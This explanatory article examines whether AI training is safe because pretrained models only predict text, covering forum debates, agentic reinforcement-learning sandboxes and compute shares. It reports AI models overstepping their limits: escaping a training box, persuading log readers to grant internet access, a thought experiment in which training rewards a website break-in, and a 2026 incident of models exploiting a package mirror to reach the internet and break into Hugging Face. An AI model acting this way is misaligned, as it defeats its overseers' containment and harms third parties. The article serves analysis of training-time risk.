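# Reinforcement learning on agent tasks and the claim that AI training is safe

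## The claim that training is safe because the model only predicts text

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the coding agents that now write much software. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. *AI Training*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights to minimize a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is.

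Most discussion of AI risk concerns what a model might do after release. Some researchers also worry about the period before release, when a capable model may already exist but its developer has not finished training or testing it. A common answer is that a model in training cannot do harm, because nearly all of its training consists of predicting stored text and involves no actions. The main statements of this argument, the inert-pretraining reply, date from 2021 and 2023. Since 2024, developers have moved a growing share of their computing into training in which the model runs code, uses tools and works through long tasks, so the reply should be reassessed.

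### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of stored text. The developer assembles a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, and a training program works through it in batches. Suppose a batch contains the words "the cat sat on the mat". Given the first five words, the model might assign a probability of 0.2 to "mat". The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word actually standing in the text: −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A probability of 0.9 would have meant a loss of about 0.1. For a passage of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the program takes the average:

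L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

It then calculates a small change to all the weights that would lower L, makes that change, and goes on to the next batch. This process is called gradient descent, and each change is a gradient step.

At each position, the model outputs a list of probabilities, which the training program uses only to calculate L. The program does not pick a word from the list, and the probabilities do not affect what the model reads next. The input at the next position contains "mat" because the stored text does, whichever word the model rated most likely.

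Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later in training. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An early use was RL from human feedback, which makes a chatbot more helpful by basing the scores on which answers people prefer. In reasoning RL, the model answers questions in text, such as mathematics problems, without using tools. In agentic RL, the model works on tasks over many steps by running code, using tools or browsing, so some of what it writes takes effect on a computer.

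Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A standard estimate for pretraining is six FLOP per weight per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Every stage of training uses compute, so one can compare stages by their share of the total, but these shares don't measure how much the model learned from each stage.

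Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. While training continues, they can run a checkpoint on tests or give it work inside the company. A checkpoint doing such work is a model in use, so the claim that pretraining is safe because the model only predicts text does not cover it.

### Two sources of the reply

An early version of this claim appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, tgb (2021) pointed out that systems such as GPT-3 learn from a fixed set of data and can only match the text more or less well during training. tgb asked how such a system could come to use threats and deception after release if training never rewarded them.

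Two days later the user jimrandomh answered that GPT-3 "is not dangerous to train in a box", meaning cut off from the outside world. jimrandomh argued that training GPT-3 involved no input or output complicated enough to raise a security problem, and so doubted whether "boxing" meant much in its case. jimrandomh also argued that GPT-3 was not smart enough to do anything clever with its surroundings. It only predicted text, which has no effect until somebody reads it.

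But for models much more powerful than GPT-3, jimrandomh thought the security of the box would matter, and gave the example of a model that trains on video games. Some games contain buffer overflows, programming errors that let a crafted input overwrite the computer's memory and sometimes take control of it, and a player can trigger some of them with the gamepad alone. Training also leaves log files, and a persuasive enough entry might induce someone reading them to give the model internet access. A model that plays games is already acting, so the 2021 answer covered only training with almost no input or output, which was how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.

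Several people on the tgb thread disagreed, but mostly about harm after training. Charlie Steiner suggested that a system might learn to model the world and then form plans that depend on whether it is still in the box. For example, it could wait for a mathematical result that would take too much computation to produce during training. Donald Hobson observed that training responds only to what a system does during training, so it cannot distinguish a system that always behaves well from one that behaves well until release. Neither argument contradicts jimrandomh's claim about the training period, but both show that a training period without harm reveals little about the finished model.

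Only Ruby, who disclaimed expertise, disputed that the training period itself is safe, suggesting that a powerful enough optimizer might break out of the box to lower its loss. This objection is weak when applied to pretraining. Gradient descent is a fixed calculation that changes the weights in whatever direction improves predictions of the text in the current batch. Nothing outside the batch enters the loss, so gradient descent cannot reinforce a break-out, even a successful one.

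The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave the fuller version of the reply in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He began with two widely shared beliefs, that more computing power brings more intelligence and that more intelligence brings more power over one's environment. Together they make the yearly growth of AI systems look alarming. Barak responded by separating intelligence from agency, which is roughly the capacity to choose and pursue one's own goals. The two grew together in human evolution, but he saw no need for them to do so in machines.

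The title of Barak's post refers to a comparison with physical strength. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak cannot, but he can lift more than Liashchuk if he drives a forklift. If strength is measured by what it can do, it belongs to the driver and the forklift together, even though the forklift has no goals of its own. Barak thought of a pretrained model in the same way. The LessWrong version of his post gives the example of a model that receives a year's physics papers and has to predict the next one. A model that did this well would be doing physics, but it would still be solving problems for whoever set them.

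Barak's post drew a conclusion about the distribution of power, not the safety of training. Barak argued there that if many agents can draw on the same forklift, a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than one with a single dominant agent, but allowed that this might be no safer. Barak made the argument about training in June 2023, in comments on Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had asked why Barak was not worried about an AI "escaping" in the near future. Barak answered that 99.9% of training consists of optimizing a simple loss over static data, that the model has no opportunity to act in that setting, and that this stage does not even train for agency. Barak also wanted regulation to focus on the deployment of AI systems rather than on restricting research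 or training.

Barak used the same percentage in the discussion of the forklift post, attributing 99.9% of the FLOP behind GPT-3.5 to the pretrained predictor and describing the rest as a light "adapter" that turns it into a useful chatbot. The figure is a round number and describes the models of early 2023.

### The argument in premises

Neither jimrandomh nor Barak set the reply out formally. Put together, it comes to this:

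1. Nearly all training compute goes into predicting stored text.
2. In that stage, nobody and nothing carries out what the model outputs.
3. Ability comes from compute, so the model acquires nearly all of its ability without acting.
4. That stage does not train the model to pursue goals.

Therefore, people have little to fear from the model itself before they put it to use.

The words "from the model itself" are needed because the reply is about harm that starts with the model. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Barak accepted that hackers were a danger during training and favoured cybersecurity rules at that stage. Barak also wanted training, testing and deployment kept firmly apart, so that no company would move from training to deployment by accident.

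One of jimrandomh's two reasons, GPT-3's limited intelligence, stops applying as models improve, but Barak's version of the argument doesn't need it. Barak granted that even the systems of 2023 could write commands that would leak their own weights if someone executed them on the server that held the weights. On this view, people are protected because no one executes the commands. This protection does not weaken as models become more able, because the pretraining program for a much stronger model still uses the probabilities only to compute L. For pretraining, then, premise 2 is about as secure as a claim about software can be. The remaining gap, which jimrandomh noticed, is that staff may read samples of the model's text and can then act on what they read.

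Barak also had a reason to expect premise 1 to last. Barak wrote that someone who wants to take 3.6 trillion gradient steps on a model "simply cannot do it by having it take actions" and wait for a reward. Stored text immediately supplies a correct answer at every token, in any quantity the developer can collect, whereas a model that acts must finish an attempt before anyone can score it. (The figure is plausible for tokens but not for gradient steps, since training programs average over many tokens before each update to the weights. The contrast still holds.) In other comments, Barak expected RL to become harder as tasks lengthen, with a weaker training signal and scarcer data, and thought economical training might therefore stay with fairly short tasks for a long time. Barak also argued from information theory that interaction with the world returns far fewer bits than it takes to specify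 a model.

Premise 3 needs more support than Barak gave it. Barak described intelligence in AI as "a monotone function of the computational resources" that go into a model, meaning that more compute gives more intelligence. This doesn't imply that 99.9% of the compute yields 99.9% of the ability, since the last 0.1% might have a disproportionate effect. The premise also requires that a FLOP spent on RL adds about as much ability as a FLOP spent on pretraining. With that assumption, it becomes very strong. Barak noted that on most tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, performance seemed to rise with the logarithm of model size. Suppose that ability also rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. An RL stage that adds 0.1% to the total compute then contributes log₁₀ 1.001, or about 0.0004, of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, which is too small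 to detect. But if the RL stage is as large as pretraining, it contributes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of that gain. So even on assumptions that favour the reply, premise 3 holds only if premise 1 does.

The reply also has to allow for the fact that a pretrained model can be made into an agent, which Barak never disputed. The forklift post lists fine-tuning, RL and prompting as ways to do this, and says that GPT, although not an agent, can "play one on TV" if prompted to. Barak gave the example of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, with 99.9% of its compute in the pretrained model and a few layers of adaptation around it. When Karnofsky objected that pretraining might already give a model most of what a capable agent needs to know, Barak agreed that it would take little extra to turn one into an agent that does very sophisticated things. But he argued that most of the training time passes before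 the model is adapted into an agent, and that worry about the system's own goals should begin when that adaptation does.

This is the strongest version of the reply, and it is narrower than the claim that training is safe. Barak claimed that the adaptation stage was short and involved little interaction with the outside world, not that it was inert.

### Which premises could change

Premise 2 is true of pretraining by definition, because once a program starts to execute the model's output, the stage is no longer pretraining. The other premises are at least partly empirical, and changes in how developers train models could undermine them.

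Whether prediction trains a model to pursue goals (premise 4) depends in part on what the stored text contains. One commenter on the forklift post accepted that predicting text mostly gives a model intelligence without agency, but argued that enough of it would eventually produce agency, especially if the text recorded the actions of earlier versions of the model. Such records accumulate as AI agents do more work. The commenter also thought competition would push developers to turn predictors into agents anyway, and cited AutoGPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly prompts a language model in pursuit of a goal. Barak instead expected specialization. He thought agents have their uses, but that prediction on static data is "hard to beat" for turning FLOP into intelligence.

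Researchers can test the link between compute and ability (premise 3) by measuring how much a model gains from a given amount of RL. The result matters less for safety than it may seem to, because if pretraining does supply nearly all of a model's ability, the model will already be very capable when it starts to act, even if the agentic stage at the end of training is short.

Premise 1 is about how companies spend money, and most of the argument depends on it. Barak defended it by arguing that nobody could replace trillions of steps of prediction with trial and error. But developers can pretrain as before and add a large RL stage afterwards, which reduces the share of compute used for stored text without reducing the amount.

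Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, expected developers to switch eventually to approaches in which RL was much more central than in the language models of the time. He told Karnofsky this in an exchange preserved in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. He was unhappy to believe it because, as a rule of thumb, he thought safety gets harder the more a system relies on RL.

Byrnes also gave an example of what a developer loses when premise 2 no longer applies. A firm gives an AI unmonitored internet access and asks it to help design a cheaper lidar unit, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After some online research, the AI proposes a sensible first step. A reviewer compares the proposal with alternatives and gives it a high grade, and the training procedure adjusts the model accordingly. Unknown to the reviewer, the AI had broken into a website to get a textbook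 on manufacturing costs, which improved the proposal, so training also reinforces the break-in. Byrnes saw a gradual progression from downloading free articles, through guessing a password, to outright theft, with training pushing the model all the way to theft. This could not happen in pretraining, because the model would have no access to websites.

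## How a model acts while it is being trained

Byrnes's lidar example was a thought experiment, but since 2025 several companies have published technical reports on real systems in which a model runs commands during training. Most of these systems train coding agents, because a program can set up a coding task, let the model attempt it and check the result without human help.

### One task, from start to score

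*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents. Each task has an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature), a repository (a software project's files and their history) at the version with the problem, and a set of tests. It also has an image, a ready-made disk with the software the project needs. A training program picks a task and requests a sandbox, and a server starts one from the image, typically with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory.

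The model reads the issue and writes its first action, perhaps a command that searches the project for a function named in the issue. Unlike in pretraining, the program draws each token of the command at random according to the model's probabilities. A harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, finds the command in the text, has the sandbox run it, and adds the output to what the model reads next. The model might then open a file, change a line, run some tests, read the error message and try again. The sandbox keeps files and running programs between commands, so each action starts from the state that earlier ones left.

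When the model stops, the training program extracts a patch, a list of the changes to the code. It applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. A patch that fails the tests scores zero. The program then deletes both sandboxes and sends the score to the learner, the part of the system that changes the weights. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that a known correct patch passes each task's tests and an empty one fails. They rejected two tasks because the empty patch passed, which would have rewarded the model for doing nothing.

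The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, puts the same process in symbols. A model with weights θ receives a prompt x and takes actions a₁, …, a_T, to which the tools return results y₁, …, y_T. The probability of action i is

π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

The terms after the bar are what the model has read so far. Everything after the prompt is the model's own actions and their results, not stored text.

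For work that is hard to check mechanically, DeepSeek had the model in training grade its own rollouts against a written rubric (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Cursor rewards code that is correct, concise and well engineered, and penalizes habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished.

### From scores to weights

A score is hard to interpret on its own, because a low one may reflect a hard task rather than a poor attempt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which both Amazon and DeepSeek use, therefore compares several rollouts of the same task. As *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) sets it out, the model makes N independent attempts from the same starting state, with scores R₁, …, R_N. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better that attempt was than the others:

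Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a coding task, of which two pass and score 1 and six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The learner then moves the weights in the direction

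(1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ ln π_θ(token t of rollout i)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout i, and ∇ ln π_θ is the change to the weights that would make a given token more likely. The update therefore makes every token the model wrote in the two passing rollouts more likely. It makes tokens in the six failing rollouts less likely, but only a third as strongly if the rollouts are equally long. The sum excludes the commands' output because the model did not write it.

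GRPO also limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. If the limit is 20% and a token in a passing rollout had a probability of 0.30, GRPO stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.36.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. To train a model called ROME, a team at Alibaba started with about 60,000 candidate tasks, estimated how often existing models passed each one, and kept about 2,000 (*Let It Flow*, 2025).

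Cursor uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts solve the task, but two score 1.00 and six score 0.99 because they took slightly longer. Standard GRPO again gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, as if the six had failed. Without the division, the advantages are 0.0075 and −0.0025. Cursor also drops the factor 1/nᵢ. That factor biases training by length, because it gives a token in a failing rollout of 100,000 tokens a tenth of the weight of a token in a failing rollout of 10,000.

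In GRPO, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so training could reinforce the break-in in Byrnes's example. It can reinforce ordinary mistakes in the same way. In Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a model tries to use a nonexistent tool, receives an error message and carries on with other calls. One error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final score.

To correct a mistake, Cursor inserts a hint where it occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This works only for behaviour that Cursor has noticed and knows how to correct. The ROME team instead assigns credit to chunks of a rollout that each end in a tool call.

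### How reasoning RL differs

Reasoning RL can use the same update rule as agentic RL. DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Reasoning and agentic RL differ mainly in what happens to the text the model writes.

A model training on a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens of working, but it reads only the problem and its own writing. A program then compares the final answer with a stored one. Nothing executes the working as instructions, so the second premise of the inert-pretraining reply, that no person or program carries out the model's output, still holds.

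In agentic RL, a model can act while it is being trained. A DeepSeek-V4 model requests a tool by writing a block of text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other text. The request becomes an action when software outside the model executes it, so whether a model with the same weights can act depends on the training program.

Programming-contest problems fall in between. The model writes a whole program as its answer and the grader runs it to compute a score, but the model sees no output and cannot try something else in response. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate service that DeepSeek has for such short jobs, alongside the company's longer-lived sandboxes.

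### Training in the users' harness

Alibaba's system divides the work among three programs. ROLL collects rollouts, obtains their scores and updates the weights. ROCK creates and manages the sandboxes, and can run tens of thousands at once. iFlow CLI is the harness, and is also a product people use to give tasks to an agent. At each turn, it assembles the model's input from the instructions, the earlier conversation and tool results, and compresses this material when it grows too long.

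Inside ROCK, a relay program intercepts each request that iFlow CLI makes to a model. During training, the relay passes the request to the model that ROLL is training. After release, it can pass the same kind of request to an ordinary model service. The *Let It Flow* team built the relay because an agent can perform much worse when the harness it uses after release differs from the one it trained with. Developers could instead copy the harness into the training program, but they would have to update the copy whenever the product changed.

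Cursor follows the same principle with Composer 2, which it built by training an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, first on more code and then with RL. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model trains in the same harness that Cursor's users get, with tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, and searching code and the web. Each sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and can run a browser and a graphical desktop. Some of the tools depend on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a second copy of its production system for training. Cursor sometimes removes a tool during training or checks a tool's inputs more strictly than it does for users.

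Huang and colleagues write that a sandbox must be close enough to a real machine to run unmodified software, including build tools, browsers and emulators. Otherwise, a model could fail a task because of a fault in the sandbox, and the training update would penalize good work. Federico Cassano of Cursor gives another reason for realism in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, which is that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment. Developers still use simulations, however. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team reports training its model in both real and synthetic environments.

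Realism also requires variety. In one week in early 2026, DeepSeek's container sandboxes used 11,266 different base images and 102,171 different workspaces, where each workspace held a task's code and the software specific to that task. Building so many by hand would be impractical, so DeepSeek has agents build them.

### Packages, the web and the limits of a sandbox

Most software depends on packages, or code that other people publish on public registries for download. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Without the right packages, a project or its tests may not run, so a developer has to install them in the sandbox beforehand or let the sandbox download them.

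The training system in *LEGO-RL* (2026) includes the packages for the tests in each task's image and restricts network access through a separate program that the agent cannot modify. Amazon's coding sandboxes block all outgoing connections by default. Blocking connections can affect scores. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 known correct patches under different conditions, 11 received a different verdict with outgoing traffic blocked.

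Other systems allow some network access. DeepSeek sets network rules for each task, and Huang and colleagues give an example in which a sandbox can reach PyPI but not npm. The rules can change between stages of a task. Alibaba's ROCK also applies a separate network policy to each sandbox. Cursor sends all internet traffic through a proxy that checks each request against detailed rules and removes sensitive information from it.

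A 2026 technical report from OpenAI covers an incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The report describes the research containers that OpenAI used for both training and evaluation. The containers had tools such as a command shell, Python, a browser and package installation, and OpenAI set their network access separately. Some tasks were meant to run without internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or packages. Containers were supposed to get packages from internal mirrors, servers that OpenAI ran in place of the public registries. Some could also read web content through a cache with centrally enforced rules.

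Agents' internet access varied between training runs. In a run on 8 May 2026, a spreadsheet task referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. This made the task impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. A run on 13 May had web access through the cache. Even a container without web access could have a connection to the package mirror, and agents later exploited flaws in the mirror's software to reach the public internet.

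Network rules also work only if the software applies them. In a live check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the sandbox software installed the block. The current version rejects the label unless it has installed the block. Amazon's sandboxes are containers, which share the core of the server's operating system with other jobs, and the model's code runs in them with administrator rights. Yan and colleagues do not claim that this setup would protect against a malicious program on the same server. Virtual machines provide a stronger barrier but use more memory. Cursor uses them throughout, and DeepSeek uses them for security-sensitive tasks.

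### What training now includes

A model executes live commands during agentic RL but not during pretraining, and developers run this kind of training on a large scale. Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. DeepSeek's platform has run more than 380,000 sandboxes at once, although some were for evaluation or data preparation. Huang and colleagues report that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

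Many copies of the model act at the same time, each on its own rollout. Amazon kept 128 rollouts going in each of several test runs, and one group of production runs needed up to 1,728 between them. The learner updates the weights from completed groups of rollouts while others continue. Cursor's system can load the new weights partway through a rollout, so a model may finish a task with different weights from those it started with.

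Individual rollouts can also be long. Half of DeepSeek's container sandboxes last more than 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Cursor reports rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and DeepSeek has adapted its RL software to sequences of a million tokens. When a task involves more text than Composer 2 can read at once, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The final score also applies to the summaries, so the model learns what to include in them.

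Some of Cursor's training takes place outside sandboxes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also gives checkpoints to real users, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before releasing it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. The model's work for customers is then also its training, and its commands and edits affect their real projects, whereas Barak wanted companies to keep training and deployment firmly apart.

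## What developers and analysts report about reinforcement learning compute

The first premise of the inert-pretraining reply is that nearly all training compute goes into predicting stored text. Barak put the share at 99.9% in 2023. Amazon's and DeepSeek's sandbox counts show that agentic RL is a large operation, but not what share of training compute it uses. Checking the premise requires compute figures for each stage in the same unit. Few developers publish these, so the evidence consists of partial disclosures and outsiders' estimates based on them.

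### Counting FLOP in RL

The estimate of six FLOP per weight per token for pretraining has two parts. Running the model over a token to get its predictions takes about two FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. In RL, the model also has to write each token before it can learn from it, which takes another two. RL therefore costs about eight FLOP per weight for each generated token:

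pretraining compute ≈ 6 × N × D

RL compute ≈ 8 × N × G

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of stored text, and G is the number of tokens the model generates. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token. For these models, N includes only the active weights. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token.

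The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute in long rollouts. It overcounts rollouts that the developer discards before the learner uses them, since these use only the two FLOP for writing. In agentic RL, the model also has to read the output of its commands, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. The rule also leaves out the processors that run the sandboxes.

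### The estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek had made it by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3. Soon afterwards Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated how much compute the RL had taken. From DeepSeek's charts, Erdil read about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek had not published the number of answers per step, so Erdil took it from the company's earlier work, as 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions. That gives

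8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹² generated tokens

and so

8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

(Erdil reached the multiplier of eight by another route, counting four FLOP for generation, because attention in DeepSeek-V3 is unusually costly, and four for working out the changes to the weights.)

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On these figures, RL used 18% as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch AI rounds to 20%.

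Erdil called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty, and the guess turned out to be far too high. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings for R1-Zero, the experimental model that Erdil's calculation covered. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers instead of Erdil's 65,536. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the limit, the model would have generated only about 0.21 trillion tokens, which would have taken 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.9% of pretraining compute. With Erdil's average of 4,000 tokens per answer, the share would be about 0.2%. Including attention would raise both percentages, but they would remain far below 20%.

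DeepSeek has also published its chip use in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating example data. The total of 147,000 is 5.5% of the 2.664 million GPU-hours that pretraining took on the same type of chip. These figures also rule out the original estimate, because performing 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours would require each chip to average about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, more than the maximum speed Erdil assumed.

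RL's share is larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. Erdil calculated that the chips pretraining DeepSeek-V3 ran at about 23% of their maximum speed. By the counting rule, R1-Zero's chips averaged 11% at most, and much less if typical answers were much shorter than the limit. The result of comparing RL with pretraining therefore depends heavily on whether a developer counts operations, chip time or money.

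### Disclosures and estimates since 2024

DeepSeek's reports show the clearest trend, because they cover three models built on the same original pretraining run. For DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL and further training on selected examples) took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the pretraining figure. Barak's 99.9% was therefore still about right for this model, although the 5,000 hours leave out the RL behind R1, whose reasoning DeepSeek had used to train V3. For R1, the figure rose to 5.5%. A year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If that cost means the original 2.664 million GPU-hours, DeepSeek used at least 266,000 for post-training, and pretraining made up at most 91% of the total. DeepSeek still listed too little post-training compute as one reason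 open models lagged behind closed ones.

The way one counts pretraining also matters for V3.2. Before its post-training, DeepSeek trained the model to predict another 944 billion tokens of stored text, about 6% as many as in the original run. Counting only the work done for this version, post-training may well have used more compute than prediction did. (The comparison is loose, because the new text came in very long passages, which cost more per token.)

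OpenAI has published a growth rate for its reinforcement learning (RL) compute but not the amount. In the livestream launching o3, the successor to o1, it showed a chart of both models' scores on a mathematics competition against training compute, with o3 using ten times as much as o1. The presenters did not explain which compute the chart measured. Epoch AI inferred that it was RL compute, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25%, which would be very unlikely if the chart measured total training compute.

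Two smaller projects disclosed enough for Epoch AI to estimate their RL compute. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours for reasoning RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converted to roughly 10²³ FLOP, or less than 1% of the pretraining compute of its base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. R1-Zero's RL took fewer GPU-hours on similar chips but was a larger share of pretraining compute, because Meta's pretraining run was about twelve times the size of DeepSeek's. A small percentage can therefore still be a lot of RL. The RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning lasted 90 steps, each with eight attempts at 64 problems. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 460 million tokens and less than 10²⁰ FLOP, or under 0.01% of pretraining compute.

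Llama-Nemotron and Phi-4-reasoning don't show that a developer can build a leading model with so little RL, because both benefited from RL that other companies had done. Before running their own RL, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Neither model's percentage includes the compute used for that earlier RL.

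In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that spending on RL was still "small for all players". He thought raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Amodei knew Anthropic's spending but could only guess at its competitors'. Epoch AI, which quotes the essay, calculates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP, comparable to the largest complete training runs of the time.

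Six months later, at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, to run RL at the scale of pretraining. It gave no totals in FLOP or GPU-hours, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. If xAI meant equal chip time, RL would still have used far fewer FLOP than pretraining.

Other companies seem to have been more cautious about spending compute on post-training. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. They put Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5%, and thought it had risen for Gemini 3 but was still low compared with other leading labs. Pretraining also took most of the GPU-hours for *Olmo 3* (2025), a model whose developers publish their data and code as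 well as the weights.

Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI as the opposite case. They say it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. If so, RL's share of training compute must have risen quickly, because RL grew while pretraining stayed fixed. For example, if o1's RL had used 1% as much compute as pretraining, o3's would have used 10%.

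The highest percentages come from Cursor, which adapts base models made by others. In February 2026, Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold for Composer 1.5, using the same base model as the first Composer, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The consultancy Digital Applied reports that post-training compute exceeded the base model's pretraining compute. That comparison is hard to evaluate without knowing the base model, since almost any serious RL effort would use more compute than pretraining a small model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that when someone asked Cursor's Sasha Rush whether the first Composer was built on an open model, Rush replied only that the company's main focus was RL.

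Cursor's Composer 2.5, like Composer 2, starts from Kimi K2.5, a public model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) both report that Cursor's own training accounted for about 85% of the finished model's total compute. That would be about 5.7 times (85/15) the compute that went into Kimi K2.5.

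But the 85% includes Cursor's continued pretraining on code, so RL made up over half of the total only if continued pretraining used less than 35 of the 85 percentage points. Cursor also did not pay for Moonshot's pretraining run, so RL could take up most of Cursor's own compute budget even if most of the compute behind the model went into prediction. A company that adapts someone else's base model will usually report a high share of post-training, which is little evidence about companies that do their own pretraining. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, so RL's share could fall.

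| Date of figure | Model or company | What it measures | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training relative to pretraining, in GPU-hours | 0.2% | Disclosed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| January 2025 | All leading companies | Spending on RL | "Small" | Amodei's statement, with no company's figures |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP | About 20% | Estimated by Epoch AI; far too high |
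| April 2025 | o1 to o3 | Growth in RL compute | Tenfold | Disclosed by OpenAI; Epoch AI inferred that it refers to RL |
| May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP | Under 1% | Estimated by Epoch AI from disclosed GPU-hours |
| May 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated by Epoch AI from disclosed settings |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | RL relative to pretraining | About equal | xAI's statement, with no totals |
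| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero | RL and example data relative to pretraining, in GPU-hours | 5.5% | Calculated from disclosed GPU-hours |
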